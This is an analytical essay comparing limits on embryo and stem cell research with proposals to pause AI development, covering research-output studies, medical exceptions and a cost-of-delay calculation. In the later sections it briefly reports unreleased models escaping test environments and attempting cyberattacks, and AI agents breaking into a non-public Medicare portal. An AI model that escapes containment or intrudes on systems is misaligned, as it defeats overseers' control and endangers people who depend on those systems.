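| Payment | California's and Missouri's rules on eggs | Receipts, and what counts as an expense | Disputes over paid fertility donors |
| Licence | Britain's HFEA | Applications and inspections | Case by case |

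### What each side gets

A time limit lets research start and gives opponents a point where it must stop. The limit causes little trouble until scientists can reach it, as they now can in Britain.

A cut-off date lets researchers use existing cells without rewarding anyone for destroying more embryos. The date has to refer to a precise event. NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001) set Bush's deadline at 9 p.m. on 9 August and specified that making a line begins when a scientist removes the inner cells from the blastocyst, so a line barely under way that evening could qualify. But researchers soon want newer cells. If legislators move the date once, laboratories may expect them to move it again, which restores the incentive to destroy more embryos.

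Allowing only surplus embryos assures opponents that scientists aren't creating embryos to destroy them. But that assurance depends on what a couple and their doctor intended, and a doctor who also did research could fertilise a few extra eggs without changing the paperwork. Some people raised this worry when NIH consulted on its 2009 guidelines (Federal Register, 2009). Others wanted NIH to fund work on stem cell lines from cloned embryos and embryos made for research. NIH refused because it saw no public consensus like the one for surplus embryos.

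Definitions can also exclude research that nobody meant to stop. At commenters' request, NIH specified in 2009 that embryonic stem cells come from the inner cells of a blastocyst. Akst reported in *Stem cell lines on hold* that three lines lost eligibility for the time being because George Daley's laboratory had made them from embryos of only 6, 8 or 16 cells. These embryos were younger than blastocysts, so it is hard to think of a moral objection that applies only to them.

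A limit based on purpose lets campaigners seek permission for the uses that voters like best. The dispute over the cloning bills showed that such a limit is hard to enforce by watching laboratory work, so legislators often also require a licence or tie the limit to a visible act, such as the transfer of an embryo to a womb.

Restricting public funding spares taxpayers from paying for work they object to. Accounts can show who paid, but keeping public and private money separate is expensive. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his stem cell work. Using private money meant raising it and setting up another laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

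Limits on payment protect egg donors from financial pressure, but they can affect people who never took part in research. By 2009 California's stem cell agency (CIRM) was stricter than NIH about payment. It restricted stem cell lines from some IVF embryos because a fertility patient had paid the egg or sperm donor. One proposal would have exempted embryos created by 13 August 2008. CIRM's *Briefing Report for September 17-18 Meeting* (2009) reports that a workshop of 13 research institutions called the date arbitrary because embryos created later were no less ethical. The agency's staff recommended restricting payment only for eggs that women provided for research.

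Licensing lets researchers propose work that legislators didn't foresee. Opponents get inspections, but have to trust the regulator's judgement.

### One Swedish stem cell line under five sets of rules

Suppose a Swedish laboratory made a stem cell line in October 2001 from a healthy surplus embryo. The couple who donated the embryo had used their own egg and sperm, gave informed consent, and received no payment.

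| Rules | Could researchers use the line? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal funding, 2001 | No | Scientists took the cells two months too late |
| US federal funding, 2009 | Yes, once NIH registered it | The couple's consent |
| California's programme | Yes | Consent from both, and no payment |
| British licensing | Yes, with approval | Ethical sourcing and the project itself |
| German import law | Yes, with a permit | The line existed before 1 January 2002, and the project needs it |

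Under the 2001 policy, Americans could have used the line with private money. Because the couple had donated the embryo before the 2009 guidelines took effect, NIH could have accepted the line under its standard consent rules or asked a group of advisers to review the documents. But if nobody had registered the line by January 2026, NIH's current pause would exclude it. Scientists with Californian grants could also use any line that NIH had approved.

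In Britain, the HFEA regulates the use of embryos to make stem cell lines but not the lines themselves, according to the Human Tissue Authority's *Regulating human embryonic stem cell lines for human application*. A steering committee checks where an imported line came from and whether the donors consented. Researchers then need the committee's approval for their project, as the MRC's *UK Stem Cell Line Registry* (2022) explains. Following the committee's rules is a condition of an HFEA licence, according to the MRC's *Code of Practice for the Use of Human Stem Cell Lines* (2010).

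The German result is the most surprising, because making this line would have been a crime in Germany, yet German scientists could apply to import it. In the United States, where making it was legal, the government wouldn't fund research on it until 2009. This difference comes entirely from the two countries' cutoff dates, which were less than five months apart. Had the Swedes made the line in February 2002, Germans would have had to wait until parliament moved the date in 2008. If the couple had rejected the embryo after a genetic test, the line would still be unusable in Germany, but the 2009 American guidelines would have accepted it.

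### Did American research fall behind?

In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 whose authors had used or made human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, foreign laboratories published significantly more of these papers than American laboratories did. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the American share fell from a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004.

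The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006), a defence of Bush's policy, accused the two researchers of setting out to show that Americans were falling behind. A stronger criticism is that they didn't compare stem cells with any other field. The American share of all research was shrinking in those years as other countries invested more, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

*Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries* (Levine 2008) compared the American share of research on human embryonic stem cells with the American share in other fields. Levine counted papers published by 2006 that cited the first report of these cells or the first paper on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. As a broader check, he also counted papers citing 50 other prominent articles in molecular biology and genetics. All the original papers dated from 1998. Americans wrote 36 percent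 of the stem cell papers, 47 percent of those on RNA interference and 46 percent of the rest, so their share of stem cell work was about a fifth lower than their share in the other fields would suggest. These totals can't show when the gap opened, and Levine noted that some research may have moved into companies, which have less reason to publish.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, followed the gap year by year. They started with 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and about 50 papers on RNA interference. They counted how often later papers cited each one, separating papers by American and foreign lead contacts. If growth means citations after the policy divided by citations before it, their method amounts roughly to this:

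effect = (US stem cell growth ÷ foreign stem cell growth) ÷ (US RNA interference growth ÷ foreign RNA interference growth)

A result of 1 would mean the policy made no difference. The result for 2002 and 2003 was 0.41, which means American stem cell work was 59 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was 51 percent in 2001 and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

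The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in support from donors by 2006. American researchers who worked with foreign partners also did better than those who published only with other Americans.

These estimates probably overstate what Bush's policy itself did. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy, announced in August 2001, came too late to explain much of that year's fall. They think uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists. NIH had never awarded a grant for this research before Bush, so scientists lost money they had expected rather than money they already had. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also increasing their support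 for stem cell research, which would lower America's relative output even if no American scientist stopped working. Many papers that cite a stem cell discovery don't use the cells. Fewer than a tenth of the articles in Owen-Smith and McCormick's original search did.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the limits had no significant overall effect. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of them, the same share as for RNA interference and more than the 29 percent for other stem cell research. After about 2007, publications rose quickly in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never funded it.

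The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found a lag in the early 2000s, but few papers appeared in those years, so the lag hardly affects the total for the whole period. American research most likely fell behind for a few years and then caught up, mainly at rich universities and in states that paid for it. *The race is on* reports that American publication slowed again between 2008 and 2010. The Bush policy is a less obvious cause of that slowdown because it was ending by then.

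The yearly shortfalls that Furman and colleagues reported for 2001 to 2007 add up to just under three years of American research. If Americans would otherwise have done between a third and a half of the world's research, the loss was roughly a year of the world's output, or less if foreign laboratories did some of the missing work. This is only a rough guide to how long patients waited, because a loss of published papers doesn't translate directly into a delay in treatments. Still, it suggests that a three-year delay, the longest in the earlier calculation of lives lost, is too long.

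Tighter national rules seem to have had a larger and longer effect. Vakili and colleagues found that Germany produced only 4 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 8 percent of other stem cell papers. For ten countries with restrictive policies, including Germany, France and Japan, the shares were 11 percent and 28 percent. Some of that gap may have other causes, since Levine found that France and Japan also did less work on RNA interference than expected.

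### Why so many laboratories used the same cells

Many scientists blamed Bush's cut-off date for the field's reliance on a few old stem cell lines. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 67 percent of papers up to 2004 used at least one line from Wisconsin, where James Thomson had made the first ones. Only 14 percent used or created a line that NIH had not approved.

*Use of hESC lines* (Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith, 2009) examined orders for the approved lines. Of 1,217 requests that suppliers filled between 1999 and 2008, 77 percent were for two Wisconsin lines, H1 and H9. Orders for Harvard's newer lines, which were too recent for federal funding, were spread more evenly, and the two most popular accounted for 25 percent. Mahendra Rao of the biotechnology company Invitrogen told The Scientist that better new lines "were essentially frozen out" (*Two stem cell lines lead studies*).

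But approval alone can't explain the popularity of the stem cell line H9. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,338 papers and found H9 in 996 of them, but another approved line in only eight. It found no connection between a country's policy and the lines its scientists used, and neither did *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010). The best predictor of how often a line was used was its age.

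Schuldt and colleagues then simulated a field with no government policy. Each new study used two lines. Each choice had a 15 percent chance of introducing a new line. Otherwise, the study used an existing line, and lines that earlier studies had used more often were more likely to be picked. A few early lines soon dominated, much as they did in reality. This makes sense because a scientist who picks a familiar line can rely on published methods and compare results with other laboratories.

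The simulation shows that the pattern could arise without a cut-off date, but it doesn't rule out that the date had an effect. California provides a better test. Of 185 studies that the state's agency helped fund, 77 percent used only lines that Bush's policy had allowed. Even among the 75 that received no NIH money, two-thirds used only those lines. Some of these scientists may have become used to the old lines because of the federal rules, so Bush's policy probably strengthened a habit that would have formed anyway.

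Because of this reliance, a change in the approval process could disrupt the field. Obama's guidelines were meant to loosen the limits, but they did not automatically carry over the lines approved under Bush. H9, the most widely used line, needed a new review, and federal support for work on it stopped temporarily. Erik Forsberg, who ran the Wisconsin institute that supplied H9, said in The Scientist's *Popular hESC line approved* that research and clinical projects had been on hold since July 2009.

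### Do narrow limits last longer?

Britain's 14-day limit is the usual example of a narrow rule that lasted, though it has only recently begun to stop research. Several other limits don't fit the claim that narrow rules last.

| Limit | Scope | Who could end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit | Narrow | Parliament | Since 1990 |
| German ban on embryo research | Broad | Parliament | Since 1991 |
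| Dickey-Wicker clause | Broad, but only for federal health money | Congress | Since 1996 |
| American rider on altered embryos | Broad | Congress | Since 2015 |
| First German import date | Narrow | Parliament | About six years |
| Fetal transplant moratorium | Narrow | The administration | Almost five years |
| Bush's stem cell date | Narrow | The president | About seven and a half years |
| First Trump limits on fetal tissue | Fairly broad | The administration | Under two years |

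All the broad limits that required a vote to remove have survived, while two of the narrowest ended soon after the other party won the White House. Whether a limit lasts seems to depend more on who can end it than on its scope. These are only eight cases, though, and some of the limits, such as the Dickey-Wicker clause, are hard to classify.

The two American budget clauses also last because they are usually renewed each year unless their opponents win a fight to remove them. The German import date shows that a statute can be fragile too.

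A funding policy can also be disrupted without being repealed. When a court order briefly blocked Obama's policy in 2010, NIH (2010) suspended its review of new embryonic stem cell lines and of all new grant applications for research on them. Scientists with existing grants could keep spending them, but a laboratory planning a five-year project would have had good reason to worry.

### Do exceptions for medicine widen?

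Opponents of embryo research often warn that an exception for medicine will grow, and in Britain it did. Parliament permitted embryo research for five purposes in 1990, added research into serious disease in 2001, allowed human-animal embryos in 2008 and approved mitochondrial donation in 2015. Australia allowed scientists to make stem cells from surplus embryos in 2002 but banned research cloning. Levine reports that Australia lifted the ban in December 2006, after an independent review.

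The American exceptions have also shrunk. In 1993 Congress wrote support for fetal tissue transplants into law, but in 2026 NIH stopped funding any research with newly obtained tissue from elective abortions. Obama opened federal funding to new stem cell lines in 2009, and NIH closed its registry to them in 2026. In both cases officials argued that researchers now had alternatives. A medical exception may therefore be vulnerable when patients appear to need it less, even if many scientists disagree.

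Other exceptions have hardly changed. Germany has not changed its import cutoff date since 2008 or extended the exception from research to treatment. Britain has not extended mitochondrial donation to infertile women who do not have mitochondrial disease.

Parliament repeatedly voted to expand the British exceptions, twice through regulations that left the rest of the law unchanged. Opponents correctly expected more requests after the first exception. Those requests succeeded when supporters could name a group of patients and a use that most members would accept.

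## Patients, cures and the dispute over pausing AI

Campaigners for an AI pause want to halt work that private companies fund and that many people hope will lead to cures, but they disagree about how much to halt. Some critics who object on patients' behalf argue against a much broader halt than the main proposals would impose.

### What the proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Training is the stage at which a system learns from data, before anyone uses it. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, according to the extract in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*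 (2026). More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but none of the leading laboratories stopped.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition is a moratorium because it has conditions for lifting it, though nobody is assigned to decide when they are met. Russell, who signed this statement too, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

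Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. A system could meet that definition well before it outperformed all humans at most tasks.

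Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

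The ban also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. The traits include the ability to automate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), in Roll Call, also lists the ability to deceive people and the ability to help design biological weapons. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Reason reasonably concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have.

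| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | When a new department has staff and rules |
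| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Never |

The "AI moratorium" that Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years while letting companies continue to develop it. The Senate removed it from a spending bill on 1 July 2025. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, regretted the removal in *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a later federal bill that would also broadly override state AI laws. Castro wanted a moratorium on state laws and opposes one on AI development, which is consistent because both positions leave developers with fewer restrictions.

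In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Like Enoch Powell's 1985 bill against embryo research, it is a private member's bill. These rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### How the bill would affect medicine

Sanders and Casar list no exception for medicine in their summary of the bill. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

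Most medical software would escape the pause because it is small. Suppose that a program performs a trillion operations to read one mammogram, and that training takes three times as many for each reading. If the program learned from a million scans, each shown 100 times, its training would take:

3 × 10^12 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^20 operations

That is about 1/33,000 of the limit. The figures are invented, but the result would be the same even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

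The precursor traits depend on what a system can do, regardless of its size. A model that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a toxin, because both tasks require much of the same knowledge.

| Medical use | The pause | The ban on precursor traits |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | Not covered | Not covered |
| A small model that designs proteins for drugs | Not covered | Covered if it could help design a biological weapon |
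| A large general model, already in use, that summarises patients' records | Further development halted | Probably covered, given what the sponsors say about today's models |
| A new, larger general model for drug research | Halted until the department has rules | Probably covered |

A hospital would therefore keep the software in its scanners but might lose the general model that its doctors use for paperwork. Casar is right that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but that doesn't settle whether hospitals could keep the general models they already use.

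### Who speaks for patients

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the bill on 3 September. Sanders and Casar had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Castro criticised the bill the same day in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The statement mentions no disease or group of patients, whereas Christopher Reeve could say which injury he hoped stem cells would repair.

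An opinion article in the trade magazine Medical Economics is more specific. In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) starts from an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. Newton then describes two tools that seem to help:

- Five hospitals used an AI system to watch 590,736 patients for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among flagged patients, deaths from sepsis were 18.7 percent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.
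- A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. The AI group had 29 percent more cancers detected, with no increase in false alarms, and the work of reading the scans fell by 44 percent.

The Swedish result is strong evidence that AI helps doctors find cancers, though finding more cancers doesn't always save more lives. The sepsis result is weaker because it compares patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts didn't, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

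Neither tool is a frontier model, the industry's term for the most advanced general systems, so both would stay in use if frontier development paused. Newton recognises this and asks people who want to slow only frontier models to say so and "write the carve-out for medicine themselves". The size limit that Sanders and Casar had put on their pause two months earlier meets much of this request, but their ban on precursor traits doesn't. The article makes a good case for protecting existing tools, but it doesn't estimate what patients would lose if companies stopped building larger general models.

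Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records from different hospitals, and discloses this in the article. Such a company may well benefit when hospitals adopt more AI. Newton also acknowledges that nurses marched in several American cities against monitoring tools that gave faulty alerts. An AI pause would not help the nurses, since they object to software that hospitals already use.

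AI company leaders promise cures too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Yet in February 2026 Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also stopped.

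LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development later that year, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The biotechnology industry never asked Congress to slow research cloning. But an executive who expects rivals to refuse risks little by offering to stop if they stop too, so the AI leaders' statements are weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than they sound.

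Supporters of a halt also mention patients. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, wants "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but no autonomous machines smarter than people. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signer, said much the same. Narrow medical tools are the proposed alternative in this dispute, as adult stem cells were in the dispute over embryonic stem cells. Adult cells could not do everything embryonic cells could, and narrow tools may have similar limits. Nobody has shown how much of the hoped-for medical progress needs a general system.

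Some doctors have asked for a halt on health grounds. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in BMJ Global Health, Federspiel and colleagues (2023) warned of AI used for manipulation, weapons and the replacement of workers. They supported a moratorium on self-improving general AI, which they considered a possible threat to human existence, and wanted health professionals to campaign for safe AI, much as doctors have campaigned against nuclear weapons.

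Disease charities and disability organisations are much harder to find in this dispute. Roll Call's report on the bill quotes politicians and an AI safety group, but no patients. Hardin lists scientists, retired officials, religious leaders and celebrities among the notable signers, but no one identified as representing a disease charity or disability organisation. Such groups may have taken a position, but those claiming to speak for patients in these exchanges are mostly a think tank, a business owner and the campaigners for a halt.

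### Writing an exception for medicine

In Britain, medical exceptions helped win votes for embryo research. Parliament could list acceptable purposes because scientists proposed each project separately, and an embryo used to study miscarriage was no longer available for anything else. But a company trains a general AI model once and can then use it for drug research, advertising and hacking. If Congress exempted training "for medical purposes", any large developer could claim the exemption by truthfully saying that its next model would help doctors.

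A trained model is more like a stem cell line than an embryo. American and German law separated making a line from using one, and Congress could do the same with AI. It could let hospitals keep using models trained before a given date but stop companies from training larger ones. As with President Bush's cut-off date for stem cells, companies would have no reason to rush, but researchers would soon complain that the permitted models were out of date. People who already have a model may also find new and more dangerous uses for it, which is an important difference from a cell line.

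Congress could also leave the decisions to a regulator. Britain's HFEA decides each application for mitochondrial donation, and the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could likewise approve a large model for a few hospitals under supervision. But the HFEA had a quarter-century of experience before it made those decisions, while the new department would have to judge the industry's most complicated products while still hiring its experts. Many of the people who understand those products best work for the companies.

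For now, a size limit is the easiest exception to check, since a developer can count the operations used in training. It would exempt most of the medical devices Newton wants to protect. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model designed for biology could be riskier than a large one that writes advertisements.

### Disagreement over scope

Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but no ban passed, because supporters of a total ban probably preferred no law to a narrower one. There is less agreement about the dangers of AI. Newton reports that President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Even people who believe the warnings disagree about the scope of restrictions. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that they needed "a more measured approach". According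 to Casar, some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Casar seems more willing to compromise than the sponsors of the total cloning ban were. In an interview released on 11 November, he favoured a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI) and thought it might win some Republican votes. If most of his allies would also accept a narrow law, the AI dispute lacks one of the causes of the cloning deadlock.

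But the narrow law would restrict AI companies much more than a ban on cloning babies would have restricted biotechnology companies. In 2002 the biotechnology industry had no plans to clone babies, so it could endorse a ban without giving anything up. AI companies already use AI in their research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban on recursive self-improvement could therefore stop work that the companies value highly, unless the law defined the term narrowly. According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term once and never defines it.

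Campaigners for a halt have some unusual allies. The 2025 signers include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expects the present course to end in catastrophe. These endorsements carry some weight, since few embryonic stem cell scientists ever asked Congress to outlaw their own work, but a handful of employees don't represent the whole industry.

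A broad alliance doesn't guarantee votes, as opponents of research cloning found. Trump could also veto a bill, as Bush twice did with stem cell funding. In September he told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Company money and private research

AI companies could fund disease charities, much as Geron and several drug companies funded the organisation behind Patients' CURe. Many of those charities would have honest reasons to want faster research. Any claim that this funding is happening would need evidence, which reporters could look for in the tax returns of patient groups that join the dispute over an AI pause.

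Supporters of a halt should expect similar questions about funding. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and ControlAI wrote the bill that Sobel introduced. Both groups' involvement is public, but readers still need to know who pays for each campaign.

Many American limits on embryo research only withhold federal money. A similar rule for AI would do very little, because private companies pay for most of the advanced work. It might even weaken safety research at universities while the companies carried on.

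Congress also couldn't copy the budget clause that blocks American trials of mitochondrial donation without first creating a licence, because companies don't need federal permission to train an AI model. Sanders and Casar propose a direct prohibition on private developers as well as a new regulator, which makes their bill closer to Germany's Embryo Protection Act than to anything Congress has passed on embryos.

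### A danger that includes patients

Limits on embryo research delayed possible treatments to protect embryos, while an AI pause would do so to protect everyone, including the patients waiting for those treatments. A person with Parkinson's disease could therefore support faster AI research in the hope of a cure, or oppose it because they see it as a threat to their survival.

Some of the incidents that prompted calls for a slowdown have involved health services. LawAI reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had broken into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This was far from a catastrophe, but sick people depend heavily on hospital and insurance computers and would be among the first hurt by an attack that disabled those systems.

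The objection to advanced AI is also easier to answer with evidence. Researchers could in principle show that a particular AI system is controllable, whereas no experiment can establish what a human embryo is owed. The British safety reviews of mitochondrial donation dealt with similar empirical questions. However, if that treatment failed, it would harm one family. A test of a dangerous AI system might itself cause the harm researchers are testing for, and a system that behaves well in testing may behave differently once people rely on it.

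Such evidence would not be enough to end some of the proposed limits. Signers of the 2025 statement also require strong public support, which safety research can't guarantee. The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

The pause in the same bill has an end condition, but officials would control it, as they did with the fetal tissue moratorium. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, or end it within months by publishing weak rules.

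### The cost of delay with the danger included

Newton calls the 795,000 deaths and disabilities from diagnostic error the "baseline a slowdown would protect". Like Daniel Perry's 4 million deaths, this figure includes everyone affected by the problem, not only those whom a different policy would save. If a pause delayed a better diagnostic system by one year, and that system had a 50 percent chance of preventing a tenth of this harm, the expected loss would be about 40,000 deaths and disabilities. That is a twentieth of the figure in the article, but still a serious loss.

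The calculation must also include the people whom a pause might save:

net lives saved = reduction in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe − lives lost to delay

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a pause breaks even when:

reduction in the chance = (62 million ÷ 8.2 billion) × years of delay × chance that AI yields the treatments × share of deaths they would prevent

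The numbers below are again invented, apart from the yearly deaths and the population.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of delay | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that AI yields the treatments | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of deaths prevented | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Lives lost to delay | 62,000 | 6.2 million | about 140 million |
| Reduction in the risk of extinction needed to break even | 0.0008 points | 0.08 points | 1.7 points |

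In the middle case, a pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Even if AI were certain to prevent every death, a year's pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.76 points. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a year's pause would remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point, should prefer the pause on this count.

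The result depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. Sanders has also warned of a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. If it killed 20 million people, a pause in the middle case would have to lower its probability by 31 percentage points to break even. In the high case, no reduction would be enough. The medical argument against a pause is therefore much stronger when the feared outcome is a serious accident than when it is extinction.

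Opponents of a pause can reply that it might not lower the risk. Castro argues in the ITIF statement that China would continue developing advanced AI and gain a lead while the underlying risks remained. If the developers who carried on were less careful, an American pause could increase the danger. Newton adds that a thought experiment shouldn't outrank a randomised trial. This objection has some merit, since multiplying a tiny probability by 8 billion people can justify almost any precaution, and no trial can measure a change of 0.08 points. But the Swedish trial measured how well software finds breast cancer, so its result isn't evidence about how likely a more advanced system is to escape control.

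Supporters of a pause reply that it postpones a cure, while extinction would also prevent every later cure and every later life, which this calculation leaves out. If narrow medical tools continue to improve during the pause, patients lose only the extra treatments that general systems would have produced. The sponsors' answer to the argument about China is international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere, which depend on China agreeing and on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

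A pause lowers the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Castro wants safety research to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. A pause could also stop some of the research needed to judge the danger. The minority on Bush's bioethics council made a similar argument about cloning. The objection is only partly right, because some AI safety research can use existing models. But a long pause could leave researchers studying systems unlike the ones they fear.

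Patients also differ in ways these averages don't show. Suppose someone expects to die within a year, and continued AI development gives a 5 percent chance of a treatment in time. If that person considered only their own survival, they might accept almost 5 percentage points of extra risk to everyone, far more than a healthy 30-year-old would. A dying patient with young children might refuse to accept that risk.
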